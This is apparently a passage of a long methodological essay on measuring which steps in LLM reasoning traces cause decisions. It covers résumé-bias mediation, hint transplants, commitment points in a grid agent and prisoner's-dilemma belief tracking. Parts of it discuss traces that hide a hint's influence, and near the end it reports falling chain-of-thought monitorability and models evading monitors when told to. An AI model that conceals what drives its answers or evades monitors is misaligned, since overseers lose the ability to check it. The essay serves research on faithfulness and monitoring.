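The second sentence matters far more to the decision, yet its measured effect is less than an eighth of the first's. Ranking by cluster effect would put it well below the first, and with 400 sentences its effect would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. A sentence that appears in 95% of cases explains little about why the model accepts the candidate in some runs and rejects her in others. If the company wants to know what the rejections depend on, the relevant number is in the last column, which shows that without that sentence the model would accept her nine times out of ten.

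Counterfactual importance avoids the problem by excluding runs in which the new sentence means the same as the old one. A similar exclusion works for clusters and needs no new continuations. Suppose there are 400 places where the model wrote the 95% sentence, each with one continuation from before the sentence and one from after it. About 20 of the continuations from before it will start with a sentence from another cluster. Comparing the outcomes of the two continuations at only these 20 places gives an expected difference of −0.70 (standard error 0.11), whereas the original formula, applied to all 400 places, gives −0.035 (standard error 0.03). Both sides of the comparison must use the same 20 places, because places where the model sometimes writes something else may differ from places where it never does.

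If the model writes the sentence every time, 1 − π is zero and so is the measured effect. More ordinary resampling doesn't help, because there are no runs without the sentence. The researcher has to force a different sentence into the trace or change the prompt.

Repetition also makes effects look smaller. Suppose the first mention of overqualification lowers the chance of a yes by 20 points and the model then repeats the remark four times without further effect. The average effect over all five mentions is −4 points. A researcher can restrict the average to first mentions without introducing bias, because whether a mention is the first depends only on the prefix.

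### Do the clusters explain the gap between candidates?

Macar and colleagues also asked whether differences in what the model writes could explain why it treats candidates differently. For each cluster, they compared how often it appeared with the Black woman's name and with the White man's. Clusters that appeared more often for the Black woman tended to have more positive effects, with a correlation of 0.25 (p = 0.004). They note that this matches the direction of the bias earlier research found in the decisions.

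For example, nine clusters in the tables are represented by some version of the sentence about whether to interview. All nine have positive effects, and seven were more common for the Black woman. Some clusters show the opposite pattern, such as "He's bilingual in English and Spanish", which was also more common for her but has the most negative effect in any of the tables. A correlation of 0.25 means the effects account for only about 6% of the variation in frequency differences, though noise in both measurements probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

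The p-value of 0.004 suggests that the analysis used fewer clusters than the paper describes. With 32 clusters for each of eight résumés, there would be 256 points, and a correlation of 0.25 would have a p-value of about 0.00005. The p-value would be about 0.004 with 128 points, or 16 clusters per résumé.

The number 16 comes up again in the researchers' next analysis, a regression. It predicts the decision in each original trace from the candidate group and the clusters that appear in the trace:

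y = α + c′x + β₁b₁ + … + β₁₆b₁₆

Here y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, x is 1 for the Black woman's name and 0 for the White man's, and b_k is 1 if a sentence from cluster k appears. Let c be the gap in yes rates when the regression leaves out the clusters. The share of the gap that the clusters mediate is then

(c − c′) / c

For example, if the gap is 10 points without the clusters in the regression and 2.25 points with them, the clusters mediate 77.5% of it. This was the average share mediated in the study, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

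The paper describes its 16 mediators as one for each sentence cluster, but gives the number of clusters as 32 in two other places. Perhaps the researchers used a coarser clustering for this analysis, or kept only the more common clusters. The mediated share can change with the clusters used, so results for both 16 and 32 would be useful.

The more serious problem is that the regression doesn't use the resampled continuations. Reading 77.5% as a causal share assumes that nothing other than the candidate group influences both which clusters appear and what the model decides. Earlier sentences influence both, and a leaning in the activations can too. The regression also assumes that each cluster adds the same amount to the chance of a yes for both candidates, whatever else is in the trace.

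A sentence that only reports the decision can mediate most of the gap in this sense. Suppose the yes rate is 40% for the White man and 50% for the Black woman, and the names act entirely through the activations. After the model has decided, it writes "he seems worth talking to" in 90% of the traces that end in a yes and 10% of those that end in a no. The sentence then appears in 42% of the White man's traces and 50% of the Black woman's. Adding it to the regression shrinks the gap from 10 points to about 3.6, so the sentence counts as mediating 64% of the gap even though it has no effect on the decision.

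Macar and colleagues say they use the regression only to estimate how much of the gap the sentences can explain, and then measure the effect of each statement by resampling. This is reasonable if "explain" means "statistically account for". But the regression doesn't show that stopping the model from writing these sentences would remove 77.5% of the bias. An average of eight shares can also be misleading when some of the gaps are small. If a gap is only 1 point, a 1-point error in the mediated part changes the share by 100 percentage points.

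One could instead use the cluster effects to estimate how much of the gap the clusters cause. On the résumé where the reminder about interviewing has its largest effect, +7.5 points, the reminder was about 21% more common in the Black woman's traces than in the White man's (assuming that the paper uses natural logarithms for its frequency ratios). If the model writes it once in 40% of his traces, it writes it in about 48% of hers. The extra 8 percentage points would raise her yes rate by 0.08 × 7.5 = 0.6 points. Adding up these products over all clusters gives the part of the gap that the clusters cause. A sentence that only reports the decision would add almost nothing to this sum, because its effect is close to zero. The calculation needs effects measured with the same name in the prompt, and it assumes that a cluster has the same average effect in both candidates' traces.

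### Which property of the sentences matters

Resampling can show that the sentences in a cluster change the decision, but not that they do so because of the property named in the cluster's label. Political scientists have the same problem when they study how texts influence people. Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* gives the example of an advertisement that attacks a political opponent. A researcher can randomly choose who sees the advertisement, but can't change whether it is negative without changing the text. If the negative version also tells people where to vote, the experiment can't separate the effect of the negativity from the effect of the voting information.

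Fong and Grimmer write Z for the property of interest and B for everything else in the text that affects the response. The effect of Z is the difference it makes with B held constant, averaged over the values of B:

effect of Z = Σ_b { E[Y(Z = 1, B = b)] − E[Y(Z = 0, B = b)] } × P(B = b)

Suppose Z is a mention of overqualification and B is a dismissive tone. A dismissive tone lowers the chance of a yes from 50% to 30%, and mentioning overqualification has no effect. If 70% of the sentences that mention overqualification are dismissive, compared with 10% of the other sentences the model could write, the yes rate is 36% after the first group and 48% after the second. The 12-point difference is a causal effect of these sentences, but it would be wrong to attribute it to overqualification.

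A simple comparison identifies the effect of Z only if the other properties have no effect on the response or are independent of Z. In Fong and Grimmer's review of 51 political science articles, two thirds of the 29 survey experiments had designs in which another property could account for the measured effect. Almost all of these experiments also used only one text per condition, so the results may depend on the particular texts.

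Clusters have an advantage here because they contain many phrasings of the same idea. But the phrasing depends on the context. The model may write "so maybe he's overqualified" when its decision is still open and "he is far too senior" when the decision is already settled.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "codebook function" for the rule that assigns a text to a category. Attributing an effect to the category requires assuming that any two texts in it would get the same response on average. In the paper's example, two biographies mention a candidate's military service, but one adds that he was dishonourably discharged. A codebook that records only military service puts both in the same category, even though voters would respond to them differently.

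For example, in résumé 39, one cluster is represented by "Looking at the skills listed: apple, Art, book…" and has an effect of −1.9 points, while another is represented by "Looking at his skills listed: apple, Art, book…" and has an effect of +3.7 points. It is hard to see why changing "the" to "his" would make this difference. The clusters may appear at different points in the trace or contain other sentences that differ more, or the effect estimates may be noisy. If a coarser clustering merged them and they were equally large, their combined effect would be +0.9 points, which looks negligible.

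Measuring each sentence's effect twice, with independent continuations, is enough to find out whether opposite effects cancel in a cluster. If d and d′ are the two estimates for a sentence, their errors are independent, so the average of d × d′ over the cluster estimates the average squared effect. When half the sentences have effects of +30 points and half have effects of −30 points, the cluster effect is zero but the average squared effect is 0.09. With 400 sentences, the standard error is roughly 0.03, so a researcher would probably notice. The result shows that the cluster should be split, but not which sentences have positive effects and which have negative ones.

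Labels can also be too general. Egami and colleagues note that researchers are often tempted to choose a more general label than the texts justify, because this makes the result more interesting. Macar and colleagues conclude from the sentence about being bilingual, among others, that mentioning information unrelated to the IT role hurts the evaluation. Another result in the tables gives this some support: for résumé 39, a sentence about the candidate's wish to work with children and in education has an effect of −2.3 points. But the sentence about being bilingual may also have a negative effect because the model has run out of relevant qualifications to list, or because the sentence takes the place of a more favourable one, such as the one about the candidate's 53 IT projects.

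An experiment could separate these explanations by having the model write several irrelevant facts, relevant facts and neutral remarks at the same points in the traces. Fong and Grimmer used a similar design to study how information about past American legal commitments affects support for protesters in Hong Kong. They wrote many versions of the text for each condition, which let them adjust for properties they hadn't measured at first. A reasoning model should write the versions itself where possible, since it may ignore sentences that don't fit the context.

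Adjustment works only if the other properties occur both with and without the property of interest. If every dismissive sentence in the hiring traces is also about overqualification, the traces contain no information about dismissiveness alone. Fong and Grimmer criticise computer science studies, including a 2020 paper by Pryzant and colleagues, for defining effects in a way that causes problems when this overlap is missing.

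Errors in the labels also bias the estimate. If a quarter of the sentences in a cluster are about something else and have no effect, the estimate of a −8 point effect shrinks to −6. If the misplaced sentences do have effects, the bias can go in either direction. *CausalNLP* (2021), a software toolkit for causal inference with text, mentions work that proves bounds on the bias from estimated labels.

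Language models may also help with the adjustment. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) proposes using a language model to produce the texts in an experiment, then using its internal representation of each text to help separate the property of interest from everything else. Reasoning traces are already written by a language model, and if its weights are open, researchers can record its hidden states at every sentence. Adjusting for those states might separate overqualification from tone, but only if the two occur in enough combinations.

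### Separate traces for finding clusters and estimating effects

If researchers use the same traces to define clusters and to estimate their effects, they can end up choosing the definition that gives the most striking result. They may try several thresholds, merge two clusters that seem to belong together, and drop one that is hard to interpret. Each choice can be sensible and still favour clusters whose effects happen to look large in those traces.

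In the published version of their paper, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) describe a more basic problem. They imagine an experiment with four people. If treated, two would write about candidates' morals and two about polarisation. If untreated, the first two would write about taxes and the other two about immigration. Depending on who is treated, the researcher sees either two topics or all four, and so creates different categories. Each repetition of the experiment would therefore measure the effect on something different, which makes it unclear what the estimate would converge to.

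A new set of 500 traces would produce somewhat different clusters of reasoning steps, so "the effect of cluster 7" has no definite meaning until the researcher fixes the rule that assigns sentences to it.

Egami and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the data at random. The researcher uses one part to find, check and label the categories, as often as they like, and uses the other part only once, only to estimate effects. If the researcher changes the categories after seeing the results, both problems return. Egami and colleagues suggest an even split by default, with more data for discovery if the categories are complicated and more for estimation if precision matters most.

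As described, the résumé study uses the same traces to find the clusters and to estimate their effects. The clustering uses only the text of the sentences, not the decisions, which limits the risk of overfitting. But choosing the highest and lowest of 32 estimates can still pick out noise. If no cluster had any effect and each estimate had a standard error of 1.6 points, the highest of the 32 would still average about 3.3 points. Estimating the extreme effects again on a second set of traces would show which ones replicate and give less biased estimates of their size.

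Splitting the existing traces in half would raise that standard error from 1.6 to 2.3 points. This loss of precision matters in political science, because every additional respondent costs money and a past election can't be repeated. With an open-weight model, researchers can avoid the loss by sampling new traces from the same prompt. They also need a rule for placing new sentences in the old clusters, such as assigning each one to the nearest cluster centre and leaving out any that are too far from every centre. They should fix this rule before looking at any decisions in the new traces.

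## Influences that the written steps do not show

Clusters contain only what the model writes, so they miss influences that it never mentions. For example, a woman's name might make a hiring model more likely to reject a candidate. If no trace mentions the name, no cluster will correspond to it, and a company could measure the effect of every cluster correctly and still miss why the model rejects the candidate. Researchers can study such influences by adding a known one to the prompt and seeing how the trace changes. They can also check which action the model would choose at each point in its reasoning and compare that with what it has written so far.

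### Transplanting traces written under a hint

Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In one version, the prompt contained a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers that matched it by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

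They then moved the trace into a prompt without the hint. They cut it after each sentence, placed the first i sentences after the plain question, and let the model continue 100 times. This estimates

T(i) = P(hinted answer | question without hint, first i sentences)

T(0) is the rate at which the model gives this answer anyway. If T(i) is higher, the sentences themselves must favour the hinted answer, since the hint is gone. (Hao and colleagues, by contrast, wrote their hints into the trace itself.)

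T(i) usually rose gradually, so the hint doesn't seem to work through a single absurd step that a model without the hint would reject. Macar and colleagues think the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall next or whether to go back and check. The word "Wait", which often introduces such a check, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint.

The rise in T(i) is limited evidence of bias on its own. The researchers selected traces that end in the hinted answer, and the last sentences of such traces normally state that answer, so T(i) must eventually climb to nearly 100%. It would also climb in traces that reach the same wrong answer without a hint. Transplanting some of those traces too would show whether T(i) climbs earlier or more steadily with a hint. The drop in "Wait" is better evidence of bias because it comes from comparing traces with and without a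 hint.

An unwritten cause can affect clusters. A hint that the written steps don't mention has no cluster of its own, but a cluster of backtracking steps would probably be smaller in traces with the hint than in traces without it. A researcher who clusters only traces with the hint couldn't notice this, because the hint is the same in all of them.

### Biased reasoning or an answer chosen in advance

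Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the model does reason its way to the answer, but with a bias. Other researchers describe traces that omit the real reason as justifications after the fact, in which the model already has its answer and writes an argument for it. Macar and colleagues grant that this is partly true of hinted traces, but they base their own view mainly on the transplants, in which the bias builds up gradually over the trace. They also cite earlier research in which more than 80% of hints failed to change the model's response.

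That figure is an average, so hints could still fix the answer completely on a few questions and have no effect on the rest. Running a single question many times gives a stronger argument. The prompt is the same in every run, so the model's activations before it writes the first token are also the same. If the model then gives the hinted answer in 50 of 100 runs, those activations can't have fixed the answer, which must depend on the tokens sampled afterwards.

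The model could still choose its answer as early as the first sentence and spend the rest of the trace justifying it. The gradual rise of T(i) doesn't rule this out, since a one-sided argument for a chosen answer might also gradually make an unhinted model more likely to give that answer. Resampling from the same prefixes with the hint still in the prompt would test this. If the chance of the hinted answer jumps to nearly 100% after two sentences, the rest is justification, but if it climbs slowly, the model is still deciding as it writes.

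### When the preferred action stops changing

Okcu and colleagues used a different method to follow decisions through the trace. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moves through a nine-by-nine text grid, where it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move, it sees the current grid and whether it has the key, but none of its earlier moves. It reasons for a median of 1,480 tokens, then moves left, right, up or down.

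At up to 80 points in each trace, the researchers forced the model to answer immediately and recorded the probability of each move. The most probable one is the preferred action. The commitment point is the earliest point after which the preferred action never changes again:

k* = min { k : preferred action at k′ = preferred action at k, for all k′ ≥ k }

Across 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 0.49, or about halfway through the trace. The preferred action changed six times on average before that point. The average probability of the move the model finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter.

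In 753 decisions, the researchers could also identify a sentence in which the model states its choice. The preferred action had settled before that sentence in 99.87% of these cases, by a median of 523 tokens. The definition makes the statement late, because a sentence counts only if no later sentence mentions a different move. If the model writes "so I should go up" halfway through, then checks that going right would hit a wall, and ends with "up", only the last statement counts. The result therefore does not show that the model almost always decides silently and writes its decision down later.

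In only 37.0% of decisions in the same study, the model settled on a preference before first mentioning any candidate move. In the other 63%, it wrote about possible moves before its preference settled, so the text may well have helped determine the choice.

Commitment points also depend on hindsight. Suppose the preferred action has a 2% chance of changing at each check, close to the 1.9% that Okcu and colleagues measured in the last tenth of the reasoning. The second half of a typical trace has about 37 checks, and the preference would stay the same through all of them 47% of the time (0.98³⁷). These traces would all have a commitment point in the first half, even though the later text could have changed the move. In the actual data, when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference still changed at least once more in 8.9% of cases.

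### Steps written after the commitment point

A language model sorted the agent's sentences by function. Before the commitment point, 68% described the grid and 25% worked on the problem. After it, the agent's preferred move no longer changed, but 45% of the sentences still looked like problem solving, while 29% described the grid and 12% stated a conclusion. A text cluster such as "works out a route" would therefore contain both steps that helped settle the move and steps that only confirm or report it.

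Grouping steps by how likely the outcome was just before each one is safer than keeping only the steps before the commitment point. The commitment point depends on what the model writes later, so using it as a cutoff would select steps partly by their consequences. The likelihood just before a step depends only on the prefix. For the hiring model, one could estimate the effect of "notes overqualification" separately for remarks written when the chance of rejection was between 40% and 60% and for those written when it was already above 90%.

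Okcu and colleagues also checked whether their clusters of hidden states change around the commitment point. The 12 k-means clusters match the functional labels only loosely (the mutual information is 0.131, as mentioned earlier), so the researchers refer to them by number. Cluster 10 contained 14.0% of the sentences at commitment points, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same traces.

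Four clusters appeared 1.3 to 1.7 times as often as expected where the model's preferred move changed. They were overrepresented both when the model switched from a good move to a bad one and when it switched back, so they seem to reflect a change in the decision rather than a particular reason for it.

### Information that the action does not reflect

The study's title, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, refers to cases in which a model has relevant information but doesn't act on it. To measure this, the researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, the key and the door from its activations, which gives a probability for each possible state. They also estimated how much the agent values each state, by looking for values g that best explain its moves. The gap is the expected value that the agent gives up with its chosen move:

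R = max over all moves of E[g(next state)] − E[g(next state after the chosen move)]

Suppose the probes assign a 70% probability to the agent being in one cell and 30% to it being in another. Moving up is worth 5 from the first cell and 0 from the second, while moving right is worth 1 from the first and 4 from the second. Moving up has an expected value of 3.5 and moving right has 1.9, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.6.

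The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after the reasoning. The probes' accuracy at reading the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with the model's information without making that information more precise.

The weak point is the values, which the researchers fitted to the agent's own moves, separately for before and after the reasoning. The values fitted before the reasoning predicted only 29.2% of the moves from new states, and those fitted after it predicted only 45.2%. The gap may have shrunk simply because the second set of values fits the moves better.

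Direct questions avoid this problem. In three cases where the agent tried to walk into a wall, it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also asked six questions about walls, the key and the door throughout some of the traces. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of any of the six answers changed in only 14 of these cases. A cluster of correct or incorrect statements about the grid would therefore explain few of the changes. (The questions don't cover route planning, which could explain many of them.)

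### Changing the text and changing the activations

To test whether the written reasoning affects the move, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt for one decision with the beginning of a trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. Over 396 such pairs, the move from the transplanted trace had an average probability of 0.598 to 0.673, depending on where they cut the trace, compared with 0.129 to 0.165 for the move the model had originally made from that prompt. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed its preferred move in 5.8% of cases.

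Transplanting only the first tenth of a trace had an effect about as large. This is odd because the eventual move has an average probability of only 0.35 at that stage in normal traces. The model's bias towards moving right might explain part of the effect. In decisions that ended in a move to the right, that move had a probability of 0.66 before any reasoning. If many of the transplanted traces ended in "right", that move could have had a high probability even without the transplant. Measuring the same probabilities on the prompt alone would show how much the transplanted text adds.

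In a second experiment, the researchers added a single sentence saying that, on another look at the grid, the correct move was the model's current second choice. They then forced an answer. The table covers the 201 cases in which the inserted move differed from the one the model eventually made:

| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Inserted move became the preferred one |
|---|---|
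| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A sentence that named no move changed the model's preference in 9.6% of cases, so some sentences can change its answer even when it has nearly settled on a move. Handwritten insertions hardly affected the outcome in the blackmail study, but here the model had to answer right after the insertion, so it had no chance to reject the sentence and return to its earlier plan. If it had continued reasoning, the final move would probably have changed less often.

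The researchers also edited the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. These activations predict how decided the model is with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a prediction based on length. But pushing them towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more than a random push of the same size did. Replacing all of them at one layer with activations from a trace that favoured a different move produced that different move in 20.8% of cases.

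The text can affect the action only through the activations, so this doesn't mean that the text controls the action instead of the activations. The comparison is also uneven. Transplanting a trace changes everything the model has written so far, whereas the activation edits change at most 12 tokens and leave the rest of the trace for the model to use. The activations also predicted how decided the model was well, but not which move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues caution that these activations may still matter causally. But their results show that finding a hidden-state cluster that predicts an action doesn't guarantee a way to change the action.

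### Beliefs about an opponent

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, report that actions settle much later, at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 30-round games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents that each followed one of five fixed strategies. After every sentence of the model's reasoning, they forced it to answer two multiple-choice questions, one about which strategy the opponent was following and one about whether to cooperate or defect.

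The difference from 0.49 may come largely from how commitment is defined. For beliefs, Tirapongprasert and colleagues look for the point after which the probabilities no longer move away from their final values, and they seem to treat actions the same way. Okcu and colleagues only require the most probable action to stay the same. In one of the prisoner's dilemma rounds, the model becomes sure about halfway through that its opponent always cooperates. About five sentences later, the probability of defecting rises sharply and stays high until the end. By the grid study's definition, the model would count as committed soon after the midpoint of this trace.

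The model's belief about the opponent usually settled before its action did. The median point at which the belief settled was 29% of the way through the trace for an opponent who always defects and 88% for one who plays tit-for-tat, copying the model's previous move. In a statistical test, changes in the belief also predicted later changes in the action better than the reverse. This is evidence that the belief changes first, but not that it causes the action to change, because one sentence about the opponent's past moves could shift the belief immediately and the action a few sentences later. The question about the opponent also lists the five strategies, so it may suggest an idea that the model wouldn't have had on its own.

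A model can abandon a belief it formed early in its reasoning. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with the wrong belief about the opponent, the model had held the correct belief earlier. A list of the clusters in such a trace might include "the opponent copies my moves" without showing that the model later abandoned the idea. The order of the steps and the model's final belief therefore matter too.

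### Words in the activations that never reach the trace

Tirapongprasert and colleagues then looked for concepts that the model represents but doesn't write. They used a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the activations at a given layer would affect the model's later output and converts them into a ranked list of words. At each token, they recorded the top 20 words and counted several word families:

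| Word family | Examples | Rounds with the family in the activations but not in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Being a victim | "sucker", "vulnerable", "naive" | 96.9% |
| Exploitation | "exploit", "exploited" | 73.9% |
| Punishment | "punish", "retaliate" | 70.6% |
| Permanence | "forever", "permanent" | 68.3% |
| Doubt | "unlikely", "confused", "stuck" | 47.4% |
| Risk | "gamble", "betray", "risky" | 46.8% |
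| Reciprocity | "mirror", "mutual", "forgive" | 2.4% |

These percentages count missing words, but an idea can be present without the words. The sentence "I would get 0 points while the opponent gets 5" expresses the worry about being a victim without using any word from that family, and a cluster based on embeddings might well include it.

Words can also turn up in the readout easily, because at 20 words per token, a trace of 1,000 tokens yields 20,000 candidates from a single layer. When the researchers divided each trace into 40 segments, punishment words appeared in 59.4% of the segments even against an opponent who always cooperates and so never punishes. They appeared in 70.4% against tit-for-tat, so the readout contains some information about the game. Counting unrelated words of similar frequency would give a baseline.

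The readout doesn't show that any of these concepts influenced the action. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest removing them from the activations at the point where the belief settles and checking whether the model behaves differently. Until someone does this, an unwritten concept in the activations is only a candidate cause, like a text cluster with a high association.

### Clustering by meaning and by internal cause

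Two traces can contain the same sentence for different reasons. The hiring model might write "she may be overqualified" in one trace because of a previous job title and in another partly because of the candidate's name. The two sentences would have identical embeddings. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) proposes a clustering method that could in principle separate such cases.

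They sample many continuations of one prompt and describe each in two ways. The first is an ordinary embedding of its meaning. The second is an attribution signature, which estimates how much various internal features, computed while the model reads the prompt, contribute to the words of the continuation. For a feature j with activation h_j and a continuation of T tokens, the signature is

a(j) = (1/T) Σ h_j × (∂ score of token t / ∂ h_j)

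The derivative measures how much the model's score for a token would change if the feature became slightly stronger. The clustering then minimises

H(C) + β [γ D_meaning + (1 − γ) D_attribution]

Each D measures how far the continuations are from the centres of their clusters, and the entropy H(C) penalises splitting them into many clusters. A higher β gives finer clusters, and γ sets the weight of meaning relative to attribution.

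The main tests used Qwen3-8B and 500 short answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions, rather than long reasoning traces. To test a cluster, the researchers took a representative answer, selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions, and strengthened or weakened them. They then measured whether the scores of answers in that cluster rose and fell with these changes. The rank correlation between the strength of the change and its effect was 0.20 to 0.35 for the joint clusters, depending on the settings, and −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone.

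The joint clusters could be expected to respond more consistently in this test, because they group answers with similar attributions, and attributions estimate how changing a feature affects the scores. Still, the near-zero result for clusters based on meaning alone suggests that answers with similar meanings may not share an internal cause.

The extra information can also produce clusters that don't help explain an outcome. When the question was who sang a particular song, the coarsest clustering separated answers by style, such as whether the song title was in bold, and each cluster contained many different singers. A company that clustered its hiring traces this way might learn more about their formatting than about the decision. The signature also averages over all tokens, so in a long trace it could dilute an influence that affects only a few sentences.

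### Looking for a cause that no step names

How much a trace leaves out probably depends on how much the model needs to write. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between tasks that a model can't do without reasoning in text and tasks where it only tends to reason in text. A model can reject a candidate because of her name without a long calculation, so it doesn't need to write about her name. A trace that contains a correct and necessary calculation may therefore still omit a bias that affected the answer.

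In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well the reasoning traces of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. However, OpenAI notes that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that told the model to do so. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale, partly because they get better at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

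A researcher who suspects a particular unwritten cause can still test for it by combining a change to the prompt with a transplant. Suppose the hiring model rejects a candidate in 60% of runs with a woman's name and 50% with a man's. The researcher takes a random sample of the traces written for the woman, cuts each one before it states a decision, replaces names and pronouns with neutral words, and has the model continue with the man's name in the prompt. If 57% of these runs end in rejection, the text before the cut accounts for 7 points of the 10-point gap. The other 3 depend on having the woman's name in the prompt while the model finishes its reasoning and decides.

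The traces have to be sampled at random. Macar and colleagues picked traces that ended in the hinted answer, so their experiment can't show what share of the hint's effect the text carries. Where each trace is cut also matters, because a trace that already states the rejection by that point would make the text seem to carry the whole effect, even if the name had determined the decision internally.

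Clusters can then help identify the kinds of step that may account for the 7 points. Some kinds may appear more often under the woman's name and also make rejection more likely, as the résumé study suggested for its own groups of candidates. No comparison of the text before the cut will reveal the remaining 3 points, however good the clusters are.
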